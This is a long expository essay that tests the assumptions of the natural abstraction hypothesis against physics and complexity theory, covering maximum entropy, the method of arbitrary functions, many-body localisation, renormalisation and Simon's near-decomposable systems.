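Most cosmologists would agree with Filan about the early universe. If the laws are reversible, a short description of the beginning also describes the present, because anyone could in principle calculate one from the other. But the early universe's entropy was low only compared with what it could have been. The radiation in the region we can now observe accounts for more than 10⁸⁸ bits of that entropy, far more than a person could store, let alone use to calculate a billiard ball's position.

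So no observer can record everything. This does not explain why an observer couldn't record 16 billiard balls to the nearest nanometre, which would take a few hundred bytes. Nor does it determine what probabilities to give the unrecorded details. There are four main proposals for where those probabilities come from.

### Ignorance and maximum entropy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes treated the probabilities as a description of what someone knows. An experimenter who has measured a gas's energy should choose the highest-entropy distribution with that average energy. This is the Gibbs distribution, which assumes nothing beyond the measurement.

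In 1965 Jaynes used this idea to explain why entropy increases although phase-space volume does not. When an experimenter sets the volume and temperature of a gas, its exact state could be anywhere in a region of phase space with volume W₀. Jaynes described W₀ as a measure of the experimenter's ignorance and, more objectively, of their control over the exact state. During the experiment the region changes shape but keeps its volume. The experimenter then measures the gas's new volume and temperature, and the states compatible with those readings fill a region of volume W′. If the experiment always gives the same readings, every state in the first region must end up inside the second, so W′ cannot be smaller than W₀. Entropy is proportional to the logarithm of these phase-space volumes, so it cannot fall.

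In this account, information is lost when the experimenter keeps the new readings and forgets how they prepared the gas. Forgetting the preparation would be a mistake in some experiments, such as the spin echoes that Jaynes discusses, which Erwin Hahn discovered in 1950. The nuclear spins in a sample drift out of step until it has no overall magnetisation, and after a radio pulse they come back into step and the magnetisation returns. Someone who knew only that the sample was unmagnetised would have had no reason to expect this, because ordinary measurements do not reveal the information about its past that the spins still hold.

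The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects to treating maximum entropy as a general rule of reasoning. In his notes *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), he argues that it works in physics because it is a shortcut for an ordinary probability calculation. Suppose a fair die is rolled in many long series, and only the series that average 4.5 are kept. In nearly all of these, about 35 per cent of the rolls are sixes and 5 per cent are ones, as in the highest-entropy distribution with that average. With a loaded die, the proportions would be different. The rule therefore gives the right answer when all the possibilities were equally likely at the outset, but it can't be used to check whether they were.

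Jaynes accepted that his approach makes the summaries depend on the experimenter. One person may study a crystal of Rochelle salt by varying its temperature and pressure, and another by varying its temperature, strain and electric polarisation. They will use different formulas for its entropy, and Jaynes thought it meaningless to ask which formula gives the entropy of the crystal. Two people who control and measure the same quantities will agree, but the method does not require them to choose the same ones.

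Wentworth argues in *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* that chaos largely determines this choice for them. Like Soares, he expects even a superintelligence to track the energy of a gas, because the molecules' motion does not magnify an error in the energy. Predicting almost anything else about the gas requires more and more digits that nobody has measured. Wentworth compares this to a randomly chosen rule that turns a million bits into one. Someone who knows the rule and all but 50 of the bits typically has less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the result.

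This is a good reason to expect observers with very different instruments to care about the same quantities. But the 50 unknown bits leave the result uncertain only if their possible values are all about equally likely, so Wentworth still has to explain where the probabilities come from.

### A special beginning

Many philosophers think that probabilities that only describe somebody's state of mind cannot explain why milk mixes into coffee. *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (de Canson, 2022) cites David Albert's work as a forceful defence of this view. In *Time and Chance* (2000), Albert adds two assumptions to the laws of motion. One is that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. The other is a uniform distribution, measured by phase-space volume, over all the exact states compatible with that beginning. Other physicists and philosophers make a similar proposal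 in terms of typicality, saying that nearly all of those exact states lead to ordinary thermodynamic behaviour and that ours is not one of the rare exceptions.

A half-melted ice cube in a glass of water shows why Albert needs the special beginning. If we treat all the exact states compatible with what we see in the glass as equally likely, we correctly predict that the ice will melt. But the laws work equally well in both directions of time, so the same reasoning implies that the ice was more melted an hour ago and has been forming by itself out of warm water. Assuming a low-entropy past rules this out. The core argument depends on the assumption too, because an observer who uses a thermometer reading to work out how hot the toaster was is also reasoning about the past.

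On Albert's account, the same distribution applies to everyone. Observers may still make different predictions, but only because they have measured different things. This is about as independent of the observer as a probability can be in a deterministic world. But Loss then depends on a fact about the beginning of the universe that does not follow from Locality.

Measuring by volume is a further choice. It is a natural one because the motion preserves volume, by Liouville's theorem, but the motion can preserve other distributions too. In the baker's map, for example, if each digit is independently 1 with probability 0.6, shifting the digits leaves the distribution unchanged, just as it does when the probability is 0.5.

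### When the starting distribution hardly matters

The method of arbitrary functions, which Johannes von Kries and Henri Poincaré introduced in the late nineteenth century, makes much weaker assumptions about the starting distribution. Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, explains it with a wheel that has equal red and black sections and a fixed pointer. The speed of the spin alone determines where the wheel stops. As the speed increases, the result alternates between red and black, so about half the speeds in any small range lead to red. Strevens calls this property microconstancy.

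Suppose the speeds at which someone spins the wheel become 4 per cent more common from the start of a narrow band that gives black to the end of the equally narrow band next to it that gives red. Red then comes up 50.5 per cent of the time within those two bands. Where the speeds become less common, black has the advantage, and the differences largely cancel. A strong person and a weak person will therefore both get red about half the time, even if they never spin the wheel at the same speed. If a third of the sections were red, both would get red about a third of the time.

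The baker's map shows what this means for observers who disagree. Suppose one person thinks larger values of x are more likely, with a probability density of 2x, and another thinks smaller values are, with a density of 2(1 − x). They give the first digit a probability of 75 per cent and 25 per cent respectively of being 1. For the first digit after t steps, their probabilities are

1/2 + 1/(4 × 2^t) and 1/2 − 1/(4 × 2^t).

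After ten steps these are 50.02 and 49.98 per cent. The two people have not exchanged any evidence, yet chaos has made their predictions almost identical. Of the four accounts, this one helps Convergence most. It partly justifies Wentworth and Lorell's assumption, in their work on natural latents, that two agents make the same predictions.

The starting distribution still has to be smooth. A machine that could set the wheel's speed precisely enough would get red every time. A person who was certain that each digit of x had a 60 per cent chance of being 1 would never come to agree with the other two, because that distribution is uneven at every scale. The smoothness requirement weakens as the wheel spins faster and vanishes in the limit of infinite speed, but Strevens points out that real wheels spin at finite speeds.

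Philosophers disagree about where the smoothness comes from. Strevens relies on how often different speeds actually occur, and requires these frequencies to be smooth in nearly all long series of spins. The probability of red is the proportion of speeds that lead to it, and the actual frequencies do not set it. Gallow's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* starts instead from the set of opinions that a reasonable person could hold before seeing any evidence. Rosenthal identifies the probability with the proportion of initial states that lead to a result, as long as that proportion is about the same in every part of the space that isn't too small.

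De Canson argues that the dynamics still do not turn a subjective probability into an objective one. The method is a theorem about a distribution over speeds. If that distribution describes someone's beliefs, so does the resulting probability of red, and if it describes frequencies, the result is a frequency. De Canson also thinks motion plays no special part, since darts thrown at a board with very narrow red and black stripes would hit red about half the time for the same reason.

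This is a serious objection to anyone who wants to explain what probability is. It matters less for natural abstractions, because observers can converge on the same predictions without agreeing on what a probability is. But they do need a similar idea of which distributions are smooth. Suppose someone described each spin by a number that was low for every speed leading to red and high for every speed leading to black. Their distribution over that number could be smooth, and they could still expect red nine times out of ten. The theorem does not exclude such a description, though it would seem bizarre to anyone who experiences speed as continuous.

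### Quantum chance

Quantum mechanics might make it unnecessary to derive probabilities from deterministic laws. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that every successful practical use of probability depends on quantum uncertainty that has grown to a visible size. They start with the smallest uncertainty that quantum mechanics allows in a ball's path and calculate how many collisions it takes before we can no longer tell which ball will be hit next. The answer is about 8 for billiard balls and 25 for bumper cars. For nitrogen molecules in air it is zero, because the uncertainty in a molecule's path grows to about 18 times the molecule's radius between collisions.

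They also trace the randomness of a coin toss to the thrower's nerves. The timing of nerve signals varies by about a millisecond, probably because molecules in the surrounding fluid jostle the channels that carry the signal. For a small coin tossed at an ordinary speed, this changes the number of turns by about half a turn, which is enough to make heads as likely as tails.

Sean Carroll suggested a bet on the millionth digit of pi as a counterexample. No quantum event can change that digit, yet most people would treat its ten possible values as equally likely. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the bet is fair only if whoever chose which digit to bet on did so without regard to its value, and that quantum noise in that person's brain accounts for this. That may explain why such bets work out fairly over many digits, but not why someone who has been told which digit to bet on, and cannot calculate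 it, should still give each value a probability of 10 per cent.

If quantum events are truly random, then even an observer with a perfect record of the past could not predict the gas, and Loss holds for everyone. Whether they are random depends on how we interpret quantum mechanics. Filan accepts the many-worlds interpretation, in which the whole quantum state evolves deterministically and every outcome happens in some branch. We then still have to explain where the probabilities come from for an observer inside one branch. Bonds, Burson and colleagues argue in *Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (2024) that in a toy model of measurement, the usual quantum probabilities follow from deterministic evolution if some of the model's parameters are random to begin with.

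According to QBism, even quantum probabilities are an agent's personal degrees of belief. *FAQBism* (2018) argues that the one-half probability of heads is not a property of the coin, since a high-speed camera and a good program could predict most tosses from the first moments of flight. This is compatible with the calculation about nerves, because the camera records the coin only after the thrower has flicked it. But a QBist would also deny that the uncertainty before the flick was a feature of the world.

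The core argument probably doesn't need quantum chance. Albrecht and Phillips mention a gas of billiard balls simulated on a computer built well enough that quantum noise doesn't affect it. They count the gas's fluctuations as purely classical because they reflect information already in the starting state, although they think quantum uncertainty would enter when somebody chose that state. An observer who could see the simulated balls only roughly would find them just as hard to predict as if the fluctuations were quantum, and would find their total energy just as useful.

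### What makes a good macrostate

In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore argue that macrostates depend on both the observer and the world. A macrostate describes a system by a few large-scale quantities, such as the pressure and volume of a gas. They reject the idea that such descriptions reflect only ignorance, because it seems to imply that "an ice-cube melts when I become sufficiently ignorant of it". But physicists also successfully describe the same fluid at several levels of detail, which would be odd if there were only one correct level.

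Their procedure starts with whatever the observer can measure and wants to predict. The observer groups together all the past sequences of measurements that give the same probabilities for future ones, and each group is called a "causal state". The current causal state predicts future measurements as well as the whole history does, and no coarser grouping does this. If today's measurements don't identify the causal state, the observer needs another variable.

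For example, the position of an object moving at constant speed does not predict its next position, but position and velocity together do. To predict how an iron magnet will respond to a magnetic field, an observer needs to know all the fields it has been in, unless they also measure its present magnetisation. The procedure can also remove variables. If the surroundings keep a litre of gas at a fixed temperature and someone measures its pressure and energy once a year, last year's readings don't help predict this year's, so the best summary for that person contains no variables.

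Shalizi and Moore calculate how well a good macrostate predicts its own future, using a cubic centimetre of argon as the example. Describing the gas's exact state takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of that information helps to predict the exact state a nanosecond later. Describing its fluctuating energy takes about 33 bits, and 29 of them help to predict the energy a millisecond later.

Two observers who start with the same measurements will arrive at the same macrostates, whatever their goals or the design of their minds, because the dynamics determine the rest. Observers who start with different measurements will generally arrive at different macrostates because, as Shalizi and Moore put it, "Nature has no preferred questions". Someone who measures the density of a fluid at every point and someone who measures only its total mass both have correct descriptions, and neither description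 is more objective. To establish Convergence, Wentworth has to show that distance or noise leaves very different observers with much the same questions.

Shalizi and Moore do not explain where the probabilities come from. They assume that we can treat coarse measurements statistically, and suspect that the rapid mixing of large systems justifies this if we also assume that the world's initial conditions are "generic". They also cannot explain why temperature is a good variable for almost everything, from gases to magnets, when most quantities that describe one material are useless for another. Their procedure would find temperature separately in each system, without giving any reason to expect it in the next.

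## Why should the surviving information be small?

A sealed box of gas preserves three numbers, while a line of perfect copyists preserves every bit of a file. The Telephone Theorem applies to both cases, so it can't establish Smallness on its own.

Low dimension was part of the hypothesis when Wentworth introduced his project in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He explained in his September 2021 update that he was optimistic because statistical mechanics already describes chaotic systems successfully by their conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and particle number. By February 2022, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, he thought the claim was "basically proven", assuming his proofs held up, but he acknowledged in the same paragraph that he had not yet dealt with the "dimension" of the summary.

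In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner object that low dimension is exactly what the claim is about. They strongly agree that our universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances, but they base this on intuition and examples rather than the theorems. In some mathematical structures, redundant information is clearly not low-dimensional, so the claim has to be specifically about our universe.

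Wentworth accepted the criticism. He replied that he had been "a bit overexcited", and that intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as more or less implying a small summary. In hindsight he called this "arguably not true in general at all". His slides on abstraction claim more modestly that, empirically, we can divide the world into chunks whose summaries are low-dimensional.

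### Five densities in a fluid

The intuitions from physics are good ones for air and water. Physicists describe a simple fluid by five densities: one of mass, one of energy, and one of momentum in each of three directions. Each obeys a local conservation law,

∂ρ/∂t + div j = 0,

where ρ is the density and j is its flow. The amount inside a region can therefore change only by crossing the region's surface.

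Other properties of the fluid have no such protection. Suppose the molecules in a patch of air happen to move faster from side to side than up and down. Collisions even out the difference within about a billionth of a second, whatever the size of the patch. But collisions can't get rid of energy, so a warm patch cools only as heat flows out of it. If the temperature of still air rises and falls in a wave of length λ, the variation shrinks to about a third in a time of

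λ²/(4π²D),

where D, the rate at which heat spreads through air, is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second. This is an eighth of a second for a wave of one centimetre and about 20 minutes for a wave of one metre.

Everything else in the fluid quickly settles to values that the five densities determine. The mass and energy densities fix the pressure, for example, and differences in velocity fix the friction. The equations for the five densities are therefore closed, meaning they contain no other unknowns.

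In a comment on the 2023 review, the physicist Jess Riedel wrote that Wentworth had correctly traced the importance of variables like temperature to local conservation, but did not seem to mention predictability, which is often considered their most important practical feature. Apart from some random noise, the future of these hydrodynamic variables can be predicted from their own present values, whereas the future of most variables someone might choose depends on many others. The remaining details are usually as random as the conserved quantities allow, so nobody needs to simulate them.

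The five densities vary from place to place, so recording them at one-millimetre resolution throughout a litre of air takes five million numbers. That is still far fewer than the 1.5 × 10²³ needed for the positions and velocities of the molecules, and the number needed falls as heat flow and friction smooth out the small features. In a closed litre box, even the largest variations fade within minutes, leaving only the totals.

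This is the best physical case for Smallness, but it depends on few quantities being conserved. Energy and momentum are conserved because the laws of physics are the same at all times and places, and collisions in an ordinary fluid are irregular enough to destroy nearly everything else. But locality does not limit the number of conserved quantities, and some local systems have a great many.

### Beads on a wire

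Identical beads sliding without friction along a straight wire swap velocities when they collide. Collisions therefore change which bead has which velocity, but never the list of velocities. A hundred beads have a hundred conserved numbers, whereas a one-dimensional fluid would have three conserved densities.

Each bead on the wire interacts only with its neighbours, so the system is as local as a fluid. Yet the beads pass each velocity along the wire unchanged. An observer at the far end can record every velocity that comes in their direction, however many there are, so the information that survives over a long distance isn't small in this system.

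Physicists call systems like this integrable. In 2006 Toshiya Kinoshita, Trevor Wenger and David Weiss built a quantum version of Newton's cradle, the desk toy with swinging steel balls. They trapped rubidium atoms in tubes of laser light so narrow that the atoms could move only lengthwise, with 40 to 250 atoms in each tube. Pulses of light then set the atoms moving in two groups, which swung back and forth through each other. After thousands of collisions, the velocities had not noticeably settled into a thermal distribution. In a three-dimensional gas, atoms also collide at an angle, and a few collisions per atom are enough to mix their velocities.

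But integrable systems are fragile. If the beads have different masses, they no longer swap velocities, and the list changes with every collision. A defender of Smallness could reasonably treat such systems as rare exceptions. Disordered matter may be a more robust counterexample.

### Memory in disordered matter

In an ordinary chain of interacting spins, energy spreads out until every small part of the chain looks thermal. If each site also has its own strong random field, neighbouring sites may differ too much in energy to exchange it, in which case each part of the chain keeps information about how it started. Physicists call this many-body localisation. According to *Distinguishing localization from chaos* (2019), the most rigorous theoretical evidence for it is a proof by John Imbrie. The proof shows that a particular spin model with strong enough disorder has a complete set of local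 conserved quantities. For 1,000 spins, this means 1,000 conserved bits, each centred on one site.

Michael Schreiber and colleagues reported an experimental version in 2015. They placed cold atoms on every second site of a lattice made of laser light, and used a second pattern of light to make the sites uneven. When the unevenness was weak, the atoms soon spread equally over all the sites. When it was strong, an excess stayed on the original sites for as long as the team could measure. Such experiments have tracked up to about 200 atoms, but lost atoms and outside disturbances limit how long they can last, so they cannot show what would happen in the very long run.

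Physicists still disagree about whether such systems stay localised forever. *Many-Body Localization in the Age of Classical Computing* (2024) describes a slow but persistent drift towards thermal equilibrium in simulations, even with strong disorder. The simulations can include only small systems, because each extra spin doubles the number of possible states. The main threat to localisation, which *Stability of many-body localization in two dimensions* (2025) calls a thermal avalanche, may not appear in systems this small. A large random sample will contain a few places where the disorder happens to be weak. Such a place acts as a small heat bath. It thermalises the sites next to it, which become part of the bath, and the process may continue until the whole system has thermalised.

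*Quantum Avalanche Stability of Many-Body Localization with Power-Law Interactions* (2026) uses a criterion under which localisation is stable if the slowest thermalisation time grows faster than 4^L, where L is the length of the system, so each extra site must multiply that time by more than four. With somewhat weaker disorder, a system could look localised at every size and timescale anyone can study and still eventually thermalise. In two dimensions, it is even less clear whether localisation lasts.

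This uncertainty matters less for natural abstractions than for the theory of matter. If a chain keeps 1,000 bits for longer than anyone watches it, no short summary of its state today will contain everything in that state that helps predict next year's. But the bits stay where they are, so an observer beyond the end of the chain learns almost nothing about the middle. Localised systems are therefore counterexamples to Smallness only over time, unlike the beads, which are also counterexamples over distance.

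Wentworth had hoped for a trade-off of this kind, suggesting in a comment under *The Telephone Theorem* that if a system conserves a lot of information along one direction, less should be able to flow along the others. A localised chain fits this description, since a site that stores its own past has no room to relay information from elsewhere. But the trade-off would limit only where information can go, so a wire full of beads could still deliver a large amount of it to the observer at its end.

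### Photographs, fossils and the colour of a brick

Information can also persist for a very long time without any conservation law. A reader of *The Telephone Theorem* gave the example of looking at a century-old photograph of a star, where the information seems to have arrived in two hops. Wentworth answered that it still passed through many layers, because the photograph had to last through every moment in between and could have degraded at any of them.

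No law of physics conserves the pattern on a photograph. It lasts because the atoms would need a good deal of energy to leave their places. A rough formula for how often an atom jumps is

rate = ν × e^(−B/T),

where B is the energy barrier, T is the temperature in energy units, and ν is about 10¹³ attempts per second. At room temperature, an atom behind a barrier of one electronvolt stays put for less than two hours on average. At 1.5 electronvolts it stays for about 50,000 years, and at two electronvolts for about 10 trillion. A modest difference in bonding separates a pattern that vanishes by the afternoon from one that outlasts civilisations.

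The colour of a brick lasts for the same reason. It depends on which compounds the brick contains and how their atoms are arranged, and this changes little unless someone melts or dissolves the brick. The colour is a short summary that an observer can read from any part of the surface.

A photograph lasts just as well, but no short summary contains all of it. A print of 10 by 15 centimetres, with ten distinguishable black or white dots per millimetre, can hold 1.5 million bits, and a good camera across the room could copy most of them. Fossils have preserved the shapes of shells for hundreds of millions of years, and a single bed of rock may contain thousands of shells, each slightly different. So the information that persists over everyday timescales is not small, even with only a handful of conservation laws.

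If the information is small only because people ignore nearly all of this detail and remember the face in the photograph, not the dots, then Smallness is a claim about observers. Another reader of *The Telephone Theorem* noticed the same problem with eyesight, where every pixel they see counts as information from a distance but their model of the world is much smaller. The reduction from pixels to a face happens after the light arrives, so noise along the way cannot explain it.

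### A theorem that begins with a small summary

Wentworth hoped that a result from statistics would show what form abstractions take. The original Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem is about estimating an unknown quantity θ from independent measurements. If the measurements follow a bell curve, their average and variance contain everything they reveal about the curve, whether there are ten measurements or ten million. The theorem says that a summary of fixed size exists only if the probability of each measurement x has the form

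P(x | θ) = h(x) × e^(f(θ)·g(x)) / Z(θ).

The summary is then the sum of g(x) over all the measurements. Distributions of this form make up the exponential family. The Gibbs distribution is one of them, with energy as g.

Many distributions are not in the exponential family. Suppose a lighthouse stands a known distance from a straight coast and sends out flashes in random directions, and detectors record where each flash hits the shore. These positions follow a Cauchy distribution, which is not in the family. An observer has to keep all 10,000 positions from 10,000 flashes to preserve everything they reveal about where along the coast the lighthouse is.

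*Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* extends the theorem from independent measurements to any causal graph in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If a summary of D numbers exists, nearly all the variables must follow the exponential form, with fewer than k²D exceptions when every Markov blanket contains at most k variables. For a summary of ten numbers and blankets of at most six variables, this means fewer than 360 exceptions, even in a system of a million variables. An algorithm could then store an abstraction as a few functions and their weights instead of a probability for every possible state.

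The theorem assumes that a summary of D numbers exists, so it cannot establish Smallness. Wentworth acknowledged under *The Telephone Theorem* that the result does not rule out high-dimensional correlations, and wrote that he hoped to find a simple, common condition that does. He did not have a complete argument for the exponential form either, though *Maxent and Abstractions*, from May 2022, offers two partial ones. According to Chan, Lang and Jenner, a later proof was wrong, and Wentworth came to think there was an 80 per cent chance that the statement itself was false.

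A reader of the generalised theorem also asked what "dimension" means, since anyone can pack a list of numbers into one. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324, from which you can recover both. Wentworth's proof uses derivatives, so it covers only summaries that vary smoothly with the data, and interleaving is not smooth. Real instruments have limited precision, so counting bits is safer for them than counting numbers.

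### What a block shares with its distant surroundings

The theory of renormalisation gives a better reason to expect few quantities to survive. Physicists repeatedly replace small blocks of a system with single variables and track how the description changes. Most quantities matter less as the scale grows, and those that matter more are called relevant. According to *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021), a central result of Kenneth Wilson's theory is that repeated coarsening can produce an effective low-dimensional model.

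Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, derived the most relevant quantity from mutual information. They consider a long cylinder of sites in thermal equilibrium. V is one section of it, E is the part of the cylinder beyond a buffer of length B, and H is a compressed description of V. They choose H to minimise

I(V; H) − β × I(H; E).

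The first term penalizes storing information about the block, and β sets the weight given to each bit about the distant surroundings.

The correlations across the buffer consist of many separate patterns, each of which fades at its own rate. If the buffer is long, only the slowest matters, and

P(V | E) = P(V) × (1 + ε × r_V × r_E).

Here r_V is a single number that depends only on the edge of the block, and r_E is the corresponding number for the surroundings. However many sites the block contains, it tells a distant observer about the surroundings only through r_V. For a wide cylinder at a critical point,

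ε = e^(−2πΔB/L),

where L is the circumference and Δ, the scaling dimension, measures how fast correlations in that quantity fade. The quantity with the smallest Δ is the most relevant one in the theory of renormalisation.

In the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical temperature, r_V is the magnetisation of the block's edge, with Δ = 1/8. The next quantity, which is related to the energy, has Δ = 1. If the buffer is three times as long as the circumference, the block and its surroundings share about 0.006 bits through the magnetisation and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ bits through the energy-related quantity. They share very little information at this distance, and almost all of it is about a single number, the magnetisation.

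The best description H stores nothing until β exceeds 1/ε², which is about 111 in this example. Above that value, H starts to track the magnetisation, and it tracks further features as β increases. Gordon and colleagues' formula closely matched numerical solutions for an Ising cylinder only three sites around.

This argument for Smallness differs from Wentworth's. Nothing in the cylinder is conserved from one end of the buffer to the other. Even the signal from the magnetisation fades, but it dominates because everything else fades much faster. Unlike a theorem about infinitely distant layers, this explains why an observer at a finite distance might need only a few numbers.

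The derivation holds only if the interactions are short-range, one quantity is more relevant than all the others, the buffer is much longer than the circumference, and β is only just high enough for H to store anything. An observer close to the block, or one who values each bit more highly, would keep a longer summary. Gordon and colleagues leave disordered systems and systems out of equilibrium to future work, though they consider their method promising for these because it doesn't require a formula for the energy. Photographs and fossils are both disordered and out of equilibrium, so the best available derivation of Smallness does not yet cover the records that count most strongly against Smallness.

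## What makes summaries work at ordinary distances and times?

Chan, Lang and Jenner object to relying on theorems about infinite limits because they think most interesting abstractions belong to finite distances and times. For example, a gear's rotation speed matters to a mechanic a few feet away, but noise has erased every usable trace of it in another galaxy. They ask whether the world has clearly separate scales at finite distances and times, or whether one scale passes smoothly into the next.

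Herbert Simon studied a closely related question some sixty years earlier. He wanted to know why scientists can treat a cell or a star as a single unit even though it is so complicated inside. He answered that many systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts form groups with strong interaction inside each group and weak interaction between groups.

### Rooms and cubicles

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates the idea with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies widely between cubicles. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a great deal. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building. Once the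 cubicles have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the rest.

*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) worked out the general mathematics of nearly decomposable systems. It represents such a system as independent subsystems combined with a smaller system that has one variable per subsystem. Over short times, each subsystem behaves almost as if the others did not exist. Over long times, it responds to the others only through some aggregate, such as their average temperature.

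Two rooms with two cubicles each are enough to show this. Suppose the coupling is 1 between cubicles in the same room and 0.01 between any two cubicles in different rooms. If time is in hours, the temperature of the first cubicle changes as

dx₁/dt = (x₂ − x₁) + 0.01(x₃ − x₁) + 0.01(x₄ − x₁),

and the other three follow the same pattern. Subtracting the equation for x₂ shows that the difference within a room fades at a rate of 2.02. Averaging the two equations shows that the difference between the rooms fades at a rate of 0.04. The average over the whole building never changes, so the four rates are 0, 0.04, 2.02 and 2.02. Differences within a room fade about fifty times faster than the difference between the room averages.

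If the cubicles start at 26 and 18 degrees in one room and 16 and 12 in the other, after two hours they are at about 21.8, 21.6, 14.3 and 14.3. After 100 hours, all four are within a tenth of a degree of 18. Someone who cares about tenths of a degree therefore needs four numbers for the first two hours, two for roughly the next four days, and one after that.

The only conserved quantity here is the total heat. A summary based on a theorem about infinitely late times would include the total heat but leave out the room temperatures, even though those are what the people in the building care about for most of the week.

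A gear's speed is useful for the same reason. If someone pushes one tooth of a small steel gear, the push reaches the far side in about ten microseconds, and the ringing dies away in a fraction of a second. Friction takes seconds to slow the whole gear. After the ringing stops and before friction slows the gear much, one number describes the rotation, even though the speed is not conserved.

### Locality without groups

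The theorem also relies on a limit, in which the coupling between groups shrinks to zero. But we can calculate the error when the coupling is not zero. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) shows that the error depends on both the coupling between groups and how firmly each group holds together.

Suppose the four cubicles stand in a row, so heat passes only between neighbours. The coupling through each partition is 1, and only the coupling through the middle wall varies. The rates below leave out the total heat, which never fades.

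| Coupling through the middle wall | Slowest rate | Next slowest rate | Ratio | Slowest rate predicted from room averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 2 | 51 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 2 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 2 | 3.4 | 1 |

The prediction from the averages is about 2 per cent too high when the wall insulates well, but 71 per cent too high when it insulates no better than the partitions, because heat then crosses the wall before the temperatures of the cubicles on each side have evened out. All three rows of the table describe equally local systems, so Locality does not imply near-decomposability.

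A long uniform row has no gap between slow and fast patterns. In a row of 100 identical cubicles, the slow patterns fade at rates in the proportions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The tenth fades only about 1.2 times as fast as the ninth, so the physics doesn't determine where to stop listing them. Heat in still air behaves the same way. Observers can still summarise the row by averaging over blocks of cubicles, but one might use blocks of eight and another blocks of twelve, with different starting points, without either being wrong.

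So the answer to Chan, Lang and Jenner's question depends on the system. A building with good walls has separate scales, while a uniform row has a continuous range of them. Simon's theory includes uniform systems such as crystals, gases and long polymer chains, which he called "flat" hierarchies because each consists of a great many similar parts. But flat hierarchies give observers no reason to draw boundaries in the same places above the level of the single part.

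Groups do not need locality either. Simon observed that in most physical and biological systems, parts that interact strongly tend to be close together in space, but that nerve cells and telephone wires can strongly connect distant places. He identified social groups by who interacts with whom, regardless of distance.

The mathematics also assumes linear equations, in which half the influence has half the effect. According to *Simon on complexity* (2013), non-linearity is a problem for near-decomposability, and the original 1962 essay does not discuss it. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) placed a chapter on chaos and other views of complexity before a reprint of that essay. As an example of non-linearity, a fire in one room may warm the next room only slightly for hours, until the curtains there catch fire. The wall insulates as well as before, but a small difference in the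 heat passing through it now determines whether the second room burns.

### Why groups might be common

Simon acknowledged that near-decomposability holds for "vanishingly few systems out of all those that are thinkable", but he considered it common in nature and gave a physical and an evolutionary reason.

Summaries work at ordinary distances and times because strong bonds get used up. Once an oxygen atom has bonded with two hydrogen atoms, the resulting water molecule can form no more strong bonds, so it interacts only weakly with its neighbours. Electric charges cancel in a similar way, so planets and galaxies are shaped by gravity, a much weaker force.

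Bechtel and Richardson's *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery* quotes Simon's figures for the energies involved: about 140 million electronvolts for the interactions between particles in an atomic nucleus, 5 for the bonds that hold a molecule together, and half an electronvolt for the bonds that fold a large molecule into shape. As with the atoms in a photograph, these differences in energy produce far larger differences in how long things hold together.

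For living things, Simon relied on a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each makes watches of 1,000 parts and often has to put down his work to answer the telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora first builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only the unit in his hands when he is interrupted.

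If each step is interrupted with probability p, the average number of steps needed to finish an assembly of n parts is

((1 − p)^(−n) − 1)/p.

With p = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten, which takes about 1,170 steps, so he works roughly 2,000 times as fast. Simon's rough estimate was 4,000.

The parts stand for things like molecules that drift together and scatter again unless they have formed something stable, so no designer is necessary. Simon concluded that among possible complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve".

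He said nobody should take the numbers seriously as biology, though he thought they probably understated the advantage. The advantage depends heavily on the rate of interruptions. If only one step in 1,000 is interrupted, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,120, so Hora's advantage falls from a factor of 2,000 to about 1.5.

A bigger problem is that the parable is about stability, while near-decomposability is about weak interaction between parts. Hora's units hold together on the bench, but in the finished watch their wheels may mesh as tightly with wheels in other units as with those in their own. The parable explains why complex things contain parts that could once stand alone, but not why those parts should still be nearly independent.

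### Parts that grow together

The parts of living things are often not separable. Bechtel and Richardson cite an argument by the biologist Richard Levins and the philosopher William Wimsatt that parts become less separable once they have joined. Each part can specialise and leave other tasks to its partners, and natural selection then adapts them to each other. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, were once independent organisms, but nobody can now understand how they work without considering the rest of the cell. Some flowering plants depend entirely on particular insects or birds for pollination, and some of those animals feed on only a few kinds of flower. A system may therefore evolve quickly because its parts are separable, then lose that separability.

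Computer simulations have raised a similar doubt. An abstract in the programme of ISHPSSB (2001), a conference on the history, philosophy and social studies of biology, describes simulations in which selection acted on many genes at once. Even seemingly unrelated genes came to interact with one another, and these interactions spanned the whole organism.

Simon later based his case on natural selection instead of assembly. In *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, Simon (2002) argues that under ordinary mutation, recombination and selection, nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster than others, and so reproduce faster. His 1962 essay illustrates the benefit of improving parts separately with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Finding the combination by blind trial would take 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting,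 someone can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 500 attempts.
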